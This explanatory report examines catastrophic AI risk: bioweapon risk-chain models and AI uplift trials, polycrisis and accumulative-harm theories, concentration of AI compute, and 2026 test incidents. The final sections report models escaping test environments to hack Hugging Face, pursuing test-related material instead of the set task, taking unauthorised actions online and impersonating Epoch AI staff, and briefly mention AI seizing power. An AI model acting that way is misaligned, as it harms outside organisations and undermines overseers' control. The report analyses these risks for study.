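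The assumption of independent steps also matters. Someone who is unusually good at one step is often good at the next, and an average can hide such people. Suppose ten of the thousand weak actors have a 0.8 chance at each step, and the others have slightly less than 0.1, so that the average is unchanged. The expected number of successes at a six-step task rises from 0.001 to 2.6, almost all from those ten. A disgruntled scientist might have no more money than the other 990 but would still count as a strong actor in the model.

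Repeated attempts can change the result even more. If weak actors could make ten independent tries at each step, their chance of passing a step would rise from 0.1 to 0.65, and about 76 in a thousand would be expected to pass all six steps. In practice, someone who lacks a skill will often fail ten times for the same reason, and each attempt costs money and may attract attention. Detection is still valuable, because it may allow a defender who can't make any step harder to limit the number of tries.

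Counting successes also ignores how much harm each one does. In the two-step example, the weak actors are expected to have about sixteen times as many successes as the strong actor, so the strong actor would cause more expected harm if each of its successes were more than about sixteen times as destructive. If only the strong actor's successes were large enough to cause a rupture, the weak actors' successes would not affect that risk.

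Most of the expected harm from chemical and biological terrorism may come from rare, very large attacks. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, past studies suggest that an attack with ten times as many deaths is only about three times as rare. If this pattern holds, attacks that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people contribute about three times as much to expected deaths as those that kill between 100 and 1,000. The paper calls its own extension of the pattern to human extinction "naive", and there are too few large attacks to test it.

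### One step harder than all the others

Montague argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that the difficulty of testing largely determines which actors might cause a global catastrophe with a newly designed organism. In his view, they would need many rounds of expensive testing, a stage he estimates to be tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. Individuals and very small organisations could not afford it. States could, but they mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves ideologically motivated groups with enough members to fund the work but few enough to escape notice.

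Montague presents this as a correction of the 2020 model, but his account of that model conflicts with its abstract. He writes that Sandberg and Nelson thought weak actors together posed most of the danger. In the abstract, they expect the perpetrator to be strong, and warn that weak actors could overtake strong ones if the chain of steps needed for an attack became short. Montague's account fits only that warning. The two papers agree more than his introduction suggests, since neither treats a lone individual as the likely source of an attack that requires many difficult steps.

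Sandberg and Nelson differ more from Montague about what new technology could change. In their model, weak actors can catch up if technology removes steps. Montague expects the hardest step to remain hard because what is missing is data from the outside world, which neither better biological knowledge nor more computing power can replace. He concludes that governments should put less effort into controlling access to biological tools and more into detecting large, hostile research programmes.

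This argument plausibly explains why a catastrophe of that kind has never happened, but the size of the gap is Montague's own estimate. He offers a theoretical model because empirical data are lacking. The model covers only the most extreme outcomes, and a society may also want to keep weak actors from causing smaller ones. If he is wrong about the hardest step, relaxing the controls would make the chain easier for the people those controls were most likely to stop. Transformer, by contrast, recommends that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, one of the controls he would give less weight.

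### How AI could move the balance

AI could make weak actors more dangerous by supplying skills they lack, as joining a group of specialists would. In the example of a thousand weak actors and one strong one, the weak actors' expected successes on a six-step task would equal the strong actor's if each weak actor's chance of passing a step rose from 0.1 to just over 0.25. If AI instead completed one of the six steps for everyone, the weak actors' expected successes would grow tenfold and the strong actor's by only a quarter.

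AI could also strengthen the strongest actors. They have more money to spend on it and better facilities for acting on its advice, and they may get the best models earlier, since openly released ones lag behind. They have little left to gain on tasks they already do well, so AI may mainly help them attempt more ambitious and destructive projects.

The table of six power levels can show both effects. If AI doubled everyone's power, total expected successes at six steps would rise from 2.0 to 8.9, and the most dangerous level would shift from the second-strongest, with four actors, to the third-strongest, with sixteen. If only the five strongest actors received the boost, their expected successes would rise from 1.7 to 3.7, and nobody else's would change. Policymakers therefore need to consider who gains access to the AI and what those actors can already do, as well as how capable the AI is.

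In an essay quoted by Transformer, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, worries that AI could give malicious but otherwise average people the intelligence they lack, and that people who already have expertise could use it to cause destruction on a larger scale. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. Developers' own tests in early 2026 supported this view, as models generally sped up experts' work and often confused novices.

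Small gains at each step can look large when an analyst multiplies them together. Walsh demonstrated this with an early OpenAI experiment in which 100 participants wrote answers to five planning tasks, half using only the internet and half also using a chatbot. He treated the accuracy scores as if they were the chances of passing five steps. The overall chance rose from 0.005 without the chatbot to 0.017 with it, equivalent to raising the chance of passing each step from about 0.35 to 0.44.

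An expert's judgement that a plan is accurate does not show that anyone could carry it out, and Walsh presents the numbers as notional. He also notes that OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between its two groups. Multiplying five small differences magnifies any random error in them along with any real effect, so the threefold increase is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as an estimate of risk.

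### Experiments with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory to test whether AI helps people with practical work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five biology tasks without human guidance. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use the internet and large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

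Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the LLM group tended to get further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for about 40% of the LLM group and 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual completion rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

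That uncertainty becomes very large in a risk chain. If the same effect applied independently at each of six steps, the central estimate of 1.42 would multiply the chance of success by about 8, the bottom of the interval would cut it by more than four-fifths, and the top would multiply it by more than 300. However, the trial offers little support for multiplying the effects. Three steps at 1.42 would give a factor of 2.9, but Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the gains fail to compound or are just smaller than 1.42.

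Novices gained much more in a study done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, across eight sets of problems, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The LLMs often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices could have got more out of them.

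One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. The novices in the laboratory may have known what to do but lacked the practice to do it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* reports another cause, which is that the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at the research organisations SecureBio and RAND found this by reading the transcripts of the laboratory trial.

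This makes the trial a poor guide to newer models. Practical skill may improve slowly, but developers can correct wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the accuracy of models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a much higher completion rate would not show that a novice could carry out a whole project. No published laboratory trial with 2026 models was known by the autumn of that year.

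These experiments all measure how much AI helps weak actors. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk chain model. They argue that AI companies focus too heavily on the lone attacker and leave threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Testing those threats would require a different kind of experiment, because a well-equipped team can already complete most of the steps that defeat a novice, and AI might mainly affect which projects the team could attempt.

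## How can many smaller harms add up to a rupture?

A rupture could come from one actor completing a long project, or from many smaller harms that each leave a society less able to cope with the next. Bales calls such a combination of harms a "polycrisis", and his threat model describes how AI could cause one.

### The polycrisis model

The model consists of three claims. Bales first claims that AI will do harm in several distinct ways. People could misuse it for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation or weapons, and AI systems could fail by accident. AI could also lower wages, raise unemployment and concentrate wealth without any single agent choosing these harms. Most of these harms would individually fall far short of a rupture. His example of a costly cyberattack is WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

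He then claims that these harms make each other much worse. This can happen even if none of them causes another. Suppose a country's emergency services can contain four incidents a month, and that an incident does one unit of damage if they contain it and ten if they don't. Three cyberattacks in a month would do three units of damage, and so would three accidents. If all six happen in the same month, the services contain four and fail to contain two, so the damage is 24 units (4 × 1 + 2 × 10) instead of six.

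Bales argues for a general version of this mechanism, in which some harms weaken a society's ability to respond to any problem. Emergencies use up staff and money, as Covid did in British hospitals, and a long series of them can exhaust people until they stop trying. Inequality can also weaken a state. He draws on Peter Turchin, and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that inequality creates a group of ambitious people who see no way into the elite and try to overthrow it with popular support. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with the most power may have the least reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

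Last, Bales claims that the combined harm could be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A few people, companies or states might gain most of the benefits of AI and use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep their position. Alternatively, nobody might be in control, because organisations that hand decisions to AI would outcompete those that don't, until AI systems made most of the important decisions. Those systems might serve narrow groups, or pursue something easy to measure, such as GDP, instead of human wellbeing. AI systems could also seize power for themselves. Bales offers no new argument that they would try, but he thinks this would be easier in a society where power was already concentrated and which had lost its ability to coordinate.

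He claims only that all this is plausible enough to deserve study, not that a catastrophic polycrisis is inevitable or even more likely than not. He compares his method with NASA's practice of examining plausible ways for a mission to fail without showing that any of them will happen.

The argument is also deliberately one-sided. Bales mentions that AI could help defenders more than hackers, that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms, and that AI might make governments more capable. He sets these possibilities aside because he wants to describe a future in which things go badly wrong. His model therefore explains how a polycrisis could happen but gives no way to estimate its probability.

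### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two paths to an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or permanent decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative path to climate change, where emissions that seem minor individually add up to a serious problem.

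A decisive catastrophe has one source, and its effects quickly reach nearly every part of society. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each affect particular sectors, and the effects amplify each other over time. The two can also combine, as in Bales's account of an AI takeover, where a long accumulation of smaller harms makes a decisive event easier.

Ten years without a disaster are mildly reassuring if the danger is a single event with a constant but unknown hazard rate. If damage is accumulating, however, the hazard rate may have risen throughout those years.

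Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then causes blackouts on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments struggling with their own crises fail to cooperate and drift into war.

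The scenario shows how smaller harms could combine, but it does little to show that they matter, because its trigger, the loss of power across three continents at once, would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A better example would start with an event that today's institutions could handle easily.

Kasirzadeh concludes that decisive risks call for central control of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. Accumulative risks instead call for many bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, so that somebody notices when separate problems start to combine.

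### A model of risks that spread

Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, built a mathematical model of how one crisis leads to another. They modelled 50 global risks listed by the World Economic Forum, including water shortages, terrorism and cyberattacks, with each either active or inactive in a given month. They compare the model to house fires in a city. A house can catch fire on its own or from a burning neighbour, but the time it takes to rebuild does not depend on the houses around it.

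An inactive risk can start on its own, at a monthly rate a, or be triggered by active neighbours, each of which adds a rate b. With k active neighbours, its chance of starting in a given month is 1 − exp(−(a + kb)). For example, if a is 0.01 and b is 0.004, the chance is about 1% with no active neighbours and about 3% with five.

For the World Economic Forum's data, more than a thousand experts scored, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each risk was to occur in the next decade. They also named the pairs of risks they thought influenced each other most. Szymanski and colleagues connected two risks if at least one expert had paired them, which gave each risk about 20 neighbours on average. They used the likelihood scores to set the differences between risks. They then searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to record which risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012, and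 chose the overall rates of internal starts, contagion and recovery that made this record most probable.

In the best fit, each active neighbour adds about 38% of a risk's internal rate, so a risk with five active neighbours starts at nearly three times the rate of one with none. On average, about 14 of the 50 risks are active at any time, compared with about 11 in the best version without contagion. The historical record is about 90 times as probable under the version with contagion as under the one without, a difference that is statistically significant at the 1% level.

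This is evidence that crises tended to start when related crises were already under way, but it is weaker evidence that one caused another. A recession could set off several risks in sequence, and because the version without contagion doesn't include shared causes, the model would count the sequence as contagion. The comparison also uses the same years that the team used to set the rates. In addition, the team had to judge from published accounts when something as vague as "global governance failure" began and ended. A stricter test would set the rates using the early years and then forecast the later ones.

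Some of the model's most striking results follow partly from how the team built it. In the model, severe income disparity is the most contagious risk. But the same expert score determines both how often a risk starts and how long it lasts, and a risk that lasts longer has more time to affect the risks linked to it. Risks that experts consider likely will therefore tend to look contagious. Four of the five risks that the experts scored as most likely are also among the five most contagious.

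There is little other work to check these results against. Szymanski (2018), in *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network*, notes that only a few studies of cascading failures deal with global risks.

### Thresholds and sudden unrest

In the risk network, each active neighbour modestly raises the chance of a new crisis, but crowds can change much more abruptly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 will join only after 50 others have.

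Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter points out that newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

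Small harms can therefore build up with little visible effect. Suppose thresholds in a large crowd are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and each new grievance, such as a blackout or a round of redundancies, lowers everyone's threshold by one point. The riot stops growing when everyone whose threshold has been reached has joined.

| Average threshold | Share of the crowd that ends up rioting |
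|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7% |
| 29% | 1.0% |
| 28% | 1.3% |
| 27% | 1.8% |
| 26% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 24% | Nearly 100% |

The first five grievances raise the share from less than 1% to 4%. The sixth is no worse than the others, but it brings in almost everyone. An analyst who extended the trend from the first five would have expected about 6%.

Average discontent is a poor guide to unrest partly because the spread of thresholds also matters. If the average threshold stays at 25% but the standard deviation rises from 12 to 13 points, the riot again grows from 4% of the crowd to nearly everyone, because more people are willing to act early. A harm that enrages a minority and leaves everyone else slightly more content could have this effect. A group can also be eager to act and stay quiet. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone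 has a threshold of 1, so each person would join once one other had acted, but nobody starts.

Macy and Evtushenko also found that large groups are more predictable than Granovetter's examples suggest. Real people sometimes act before enough others have joined, or hold back after they have. In simulated groups of 100 near the tipping point, only a quarter of riots reached nearly everyone when people followed their thresholds exactly. When each person's behaviour was slightly random, all the riots eventually did. Groups of ten remained hard to predict. Randomness could also start unrest in groups that had too few instigators, so the general level of discontent may be more useful for predicting whether unrest will happen than when.

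Discontent is also hard to measure where it is dangerous to express. The economist Timur Kuran called it "preference falsification" when people publicly support something they privately oppose. He used the idea to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union came as surprises. In his account, people hide their opposition when it is risky to show, and the risk falls as more people show it. A government can therefore look secure until a minor event leads a few people to speak out, which makes it safer for others to follow. Two countries might both report 95% support for their rulers, even if 10% of people privately oppose them in one and 70% in the other.

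### Shared suppliers and lost safeguards

Concentration can expose several sectors to a common-cause failure. If a hospital, a bank and a newspaper all rely on one company's AI model, a fault in that model could disrupt medical care, payments and news in the same week. Kasirzadeh gives the example of corrupted data spreading through a shared training pipeline. A second AI supplier might prevent such a failure, but separating the hospital's network from the bank's would not, because both would still rely on the same model.

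A shared supplier may reduce ordinary faults, since a large company can afford better security and repair all its customers' systems with one update. But Bales notes that AI could make fewer errors than the systems it replaces and still do more harm if its rare failures bring down whole networks.

Differences between organisations can limit how far a failure spreads. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, describes a model in which very similar agents all survive until conditions get slightly worse, then all fail together. When agents differ more, some are strong enough to withstand the shock and don't pass it on. He adds that chains of bank failures have stopped at banks with enough capital to absorb the losses.

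Concentration can also remove institutions that would have stopped a failure from spreading. Suppose each failure would cause 1.6 others without intervention, but regulators, courts, journalists and rival companies prevent half of those. Each failure then causes 0.8 others on average, so one initial failure leads to five in total, including itself (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). If mergers or budget cuts reduce the share prevented to 40%, the total rises to 25. At 30%, each failure causes more than one other on average, and the chain can continue until most of what could fail has failed.

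These institutions also need different blind spots, and they could end up with the same ones if they all rely on the same AI model. But some concentration can help a society respond. Schweitzer describes how central banks slowed the 2008 financial crisis to gain time, and accepted the failure of some smaller banks in exchange. A country with only small, independent banks might have had no institution able to do this.

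### Can societies adapt quickly enough?

Societies also repair damage, which could prevent small harms from adding up to a rupture. Suppose AI causes ten units of damage a year, society repairs 30% of the accumulated damage each year, and a rupture occurs at 50 units. Damage levels off at about 33 units, so no rupture occurs, however long the harms continue. If the repair rate then falls to 15%, damage rises towards 67 units and passes 50 in the fifth year.

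Whether societies can adapt therefore depends on how fast they repair damage and whether the harms themselves slow that repair. Bales's argument relies heavily on harms slowing repair, but there is some evidence against this. Szymanski and colleagues tried versions of their model in which the state of neighbouring risks could affect how quickly a crisis ended. In the best fit, these effects were zero, so they found no sign that crises ended sooner when neighbouring risks were inactive. Their data are too rough to settle the question and cover 13 years without a global rupture.

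Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but argues that the modern world is much more closely connected. She points to Covid, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid shows how far a shock can travel, but also that institutions can adapt, since most of those it disrupted kept working or recovered.

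Recovery can still take a long time. Schweitzer cites Switzerland, where 50.3% of voters rejected closer ties with Europe in a divisive 1992 referendum. By his account, the agreements that followed took about twenty years to produce improvements that most Swiss people could notice. He also warns that failed states and corrupt governments can be quite stable. A society may therefore adapt to damage without repairing it, and the old order may never return.

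### Could any outcome fit the theory?

A harder objection to answer is that almost any outcome can fit an account of interacting harms. Bales allows that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or weaken a state until a coup replaces its government with a stronger one, so neither a rise nor a fall in state capacity would be evidence against his model.

It is easy in hindsight to write a story in which smaller harms add up to a collapse. Szymanski and colleagues, for example, trace a path on Easter Island from deforestation to failing agriculture and civil unrest. But someone who studies only collapses will not learn how often societies lost their forests and survived.

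Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that the accumulative model is too complex to predict anything. She sees this complexity as an advantage, because it encourages people to look for warning signs and critical thresholds, and she proposes using simulations to refine the hypothesis. However, she does not say where the thresholds are. Unless they are specified, a supporter can always explain a society's survival by saying it has not reached its threshold yet.

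Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable, just as adding steps lowers the probability in the risk chain model. Many different scenarios could still add up to a substantial risk, but an estimate would have to cover all of them, including those in which AI helps.

The theory makes testable predictions. Schweitzer explains that ecologists use recovery time as a measure of resilience, because a habitat that takes longer and longer to recover may not survive the next shock. If AI-related harms are weakening societies, the most affected countries should take longer to recover from similar blackouts, strikes and cyberattacks as the harms accumulate. Stable or falling recovery times would count against the theory. The role of shared suppliers is easier to test. Researchers could record which hospitals, banks and government agencies depend on each AI company, and check whether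 the damage from an outage follows those connections.

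## How concentrated is advanced AI capability?

The number of AI companies a society depends on varies with the type of capability. A handful of companies own most of the world's AI chips, and an overlapping handful use them to build the most advanced models. Other developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Only a developer's own staff and a few outside testers can use its unreleased models.

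### Computing power

The best public figures are for computing power, or "compute", which developers need to train models and to run them for customers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. With a million of these, a developer could do dozens of training runs as large as GPT-4's at once.

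| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

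The Herfindahl index for these shares is 0.22, barely above the 0.20 that five equal developers would have. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because Epoch AI is unsure how the two companies divide their compute between AI laboratories and other businesses. Even the most unequal shares within the table's ranges give an index of only 0.28.

This index measures only how evenly computing power is divided among the five. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the dataset starts with the largest American developers, partly because its researchers know that industry best. The dataset omits Chinese developers and smaller companies elsewhere. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five together probably had under half.

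A worldwide index could depend heavily on how the missing compute is distributed. If the five used half of the world's AI compute, they would contribute about 0.06 to the index. The total would stay close to 0.06 if thousands of small users shared the other half, but would be about 0.31 if a single organisation used all of it.

### Owners and tenants

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone owned about a quarter. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

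OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, has also begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic therefore rents from two of its four rivals in the table.

Some AI developers rent their computing power from other companies, which makes it harder to say how many separate actors there are. A developer that rents decides what to train, but an outage at its provider could stop its work, and a provider that is also a competitor could decline to renew the contract. All of the providers except Google get most of their AI compute from Nvidia, so a serious fault in Nvidia's chips could affect most of the industry at once.

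The ownership figures are also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of the world's compute in a group called "Other", and its Chinese total excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, whom Epoch AI cites, estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, but closing the gap with the American owners would take millions.

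### Models and the changing lead

Compute is only a rough guide to how good a company's models are. Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, yet Epoch AI describes the leading Chinese laboratories as globally competitive in capability or technical progress. An index based on compute would therefore overstate American developers' lead.

Open models spread capability further. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify a copy. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, a policy that relies on a few companies to refuse dangerous requests delays access to such help by about four months, after which people can get similar help from a model that no company controls. Running a large open model still takes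 expensive hardware, so the delay is longer for individuals than for organisations.

The developer with the best released model changes often, which can make the field look more open than it is. A company needs billions of dollars' worth of chips to stay in the top group, but which member leads may depend mostly on who released a model last.

Suppose three developers improve at the same pace. Each releases a model every six months, and the releases are spaced two months apart. The newest model is always the best, so the lead changes six times a year, but the same three companies hold the top three places. A fourth developer seven months behind would never reach third place. One four months behind would take third place with each release but soon lose it, and would never reach second.

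Frequent changes in which company leads are therefore weak evidence that newcomers can compete. A new company joining the top group, or an old one falling out of it, would be stronger evidence.

A company's rank also depends on the measure. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI had the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025. By the end of that year, xAI was probably last of the five companies in total compute.

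### Revenue and unreleased models

Shares of AI revenue are hard to calculate because much of the income is indirect. Google and Meta both credit AI with recent growth in their advertising businesses, but Epoch AI notes that neither publishes figures for AI's contribution. Adding up the companies' revenue would also count some money twice, such as a dollar that a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic then pays Amazon for compute. Spending is a better guide to scale. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

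AI capability is most concentrated before a model is released, because one company controls the model and outsiders can usually use it only if the company invites them to test it. Developers can also run a model without the safeguards that restrict ordinary customers, so their staff may be able to do things with it that nobody else can.

Comparisons between released models don't measure the advantage a developer gets from using its models before release. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that is four months behind the public version is seven months behind what the developer's own staff can use. No public dataset records how long each company holds its models back, so nobody can calculate an index for this kind of access.

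### What concentrates capability and what spreads it

The cost of chips is the clearest pressure towards concentration. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and finds that their performance doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025, owned by xAI, had 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion. If costs kept doubling every year, the leading system in March 2027 would cost about $28 billion.

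Under the same trends, computing performance grew faster than cost, so the price of a given level of performance fell by about a fifth a year. At that rate, matching the 2025 system would cost about $4.4 billion by March 2027. The number of organisations that can afford to lead may therefore shrink while the number that can reach a given dangerous capability grows. Both the strong-actor and the weak-actor risks in Sandberg and Nelson's model could then increase at the same time.

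Revenue from customers can also pay for more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute at a faster rate than the world total, and Epoch AI expects this to continue in 2026.

AI that helps with AI research could widen the gap further. Suppose a developer is four months ahead and has an internal model that makes its research 50% faster than its rival's. After a year it would be ten months ahead, measured at the rival's pace. If the developer sold the model as soon as it was ready, the rival could work just as fast and the lead would stay at four months. The size of this effect depends on how much the models speed up research and how long developers keep the best ones to themselves.

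Being able to rent chips makes advanced AI capability less concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the top group without owning many chips, and more than half of the world's AI compute is probably in use outside the five leading laboratories. Some of that compute could support a new competitor, although much of it is already used for other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements people see.

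ANI's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* reports on a speech at Yale in November 2026 by Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve. Barr was concerned that small businesses may be unable to keep up with leading companies, because AI depends on large amounts of data and computing power and on constantly improving the models. But he also said that vigorous competition had so far kept access to AI "fairly broad". Even with broad access, businesses don't control the AI they use, because a company can change its prices or withdraw a model that thousands of them rely on.

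### Shared money

The companies also depend on the same investors and on each other's spending. In September 2026, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey warned that concentrated and intertwined AI investments could lead to a market correction (TechRadar, *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*). A month later, *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reported that the Bank had pointed to about $450 billion of AI debt issued that year.

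ANI's *AIs biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power* quotes a post by Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at the Indian government's policy institute NITI Aayog. She argued that when the same companies fund, supply and buy from each other, it is hard to tell how much of their growth comes from real demand. For example, if a chip maker invests in a developer that spends the money on chips, the chip maker's sales rise even if no outside customer has bought anything. A fall in demand could then hurt investors, suppliers and developers together.

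### One contractor and four developers

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside computer systems during security tests. Developers run such tests before releasing a model to measure how well it can attack practice targets. Most of the incidents first reported had the same cause, though they looked like separate failures at four rival companies.

The first to become public was an exception. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its test runs for cases where its Claude models had reached the internet when they should not have, and it reported three incidents on 30 July. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that these incidents involved six runs, the earliest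 in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model that Anthropic did not intend to release.

All three of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests with Irregular, an Israeli security company. OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in an Irregular test. In early August, Meta confirmed that its own incident also involved Irregular (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google, the last of the four, confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

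Irregular says the breaches disclosed by all four companies were part of the same issue. Its test environment was connected to the internet when it should have been sealed. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said the models had not subverted any safeguards.

The companies' accounts don't make clear who gave the first warning. Irregular says it told the developers in late July, but Anthropic says it notified Irregular on 27 July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both could be true if Anthropic's message led Irregular to warn the other developers.

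This is a real common-cause failure, like the earlier example of food distributors that share a supplier. Someone estimating a hazard rate from the Irregular cases should therefore count one containment failure, even though it affected four developers.

Irregular's job was to help the developers find dangers, so the failure also affected one of the protections against disaster. Extra checks reduce risk only if they miss different problems, and here four rival developers had all hired Irregular. Sharing one company did make the repair easier, since correcting its environment protected all its clients. Lahav said the fix took less than a day.

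A rival still helped to expose the problem. Anthropic looked for breaches by its models only because OpenAI had reported a different one. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations its models had entered knew about the breaches until the week Anthropic announced them.

### Incidents with other causes

Constantin argues that the Irregular cases are more about managing a supplier than about what the models can do, because a model that has been told it is in an exercise is following instructions when it attacks a target. That reading is reasonable, but a properly sealed environment at Irregular would not have prevented several other cases.

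The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's test environment, and the models found a way out themselves. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating this attack and the Irregular error as one story. The activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigators believe the models were looking for material related to the test instead of solving the problem OpenAI had set, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face said the only customer content the models accessed was five datasets, so the damage fell far short of a social disruption.

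Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a series of unauthorised actions that Mythos 5 took on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In October, AI agents in a test involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. They did not reach any private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

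Developers may therefore share a weakness besides their contractor. If they train models in similar ways, their models may all tend to pursue tasks beyond the limits people set. Correcting this tendency would be much harder than correcting a test environment, and using different contractors would not help. The public accounts are too varied to establish how common the tendency is.

### Why the incidents are hard to count

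In Anthropic's review, models attacked outsiders in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate for models that are online can't be calculated without knowing how many of those runs were connected to the internet. Without comparable figures from the other developers, nobody can tell whose models are most likely to attack outsiders.

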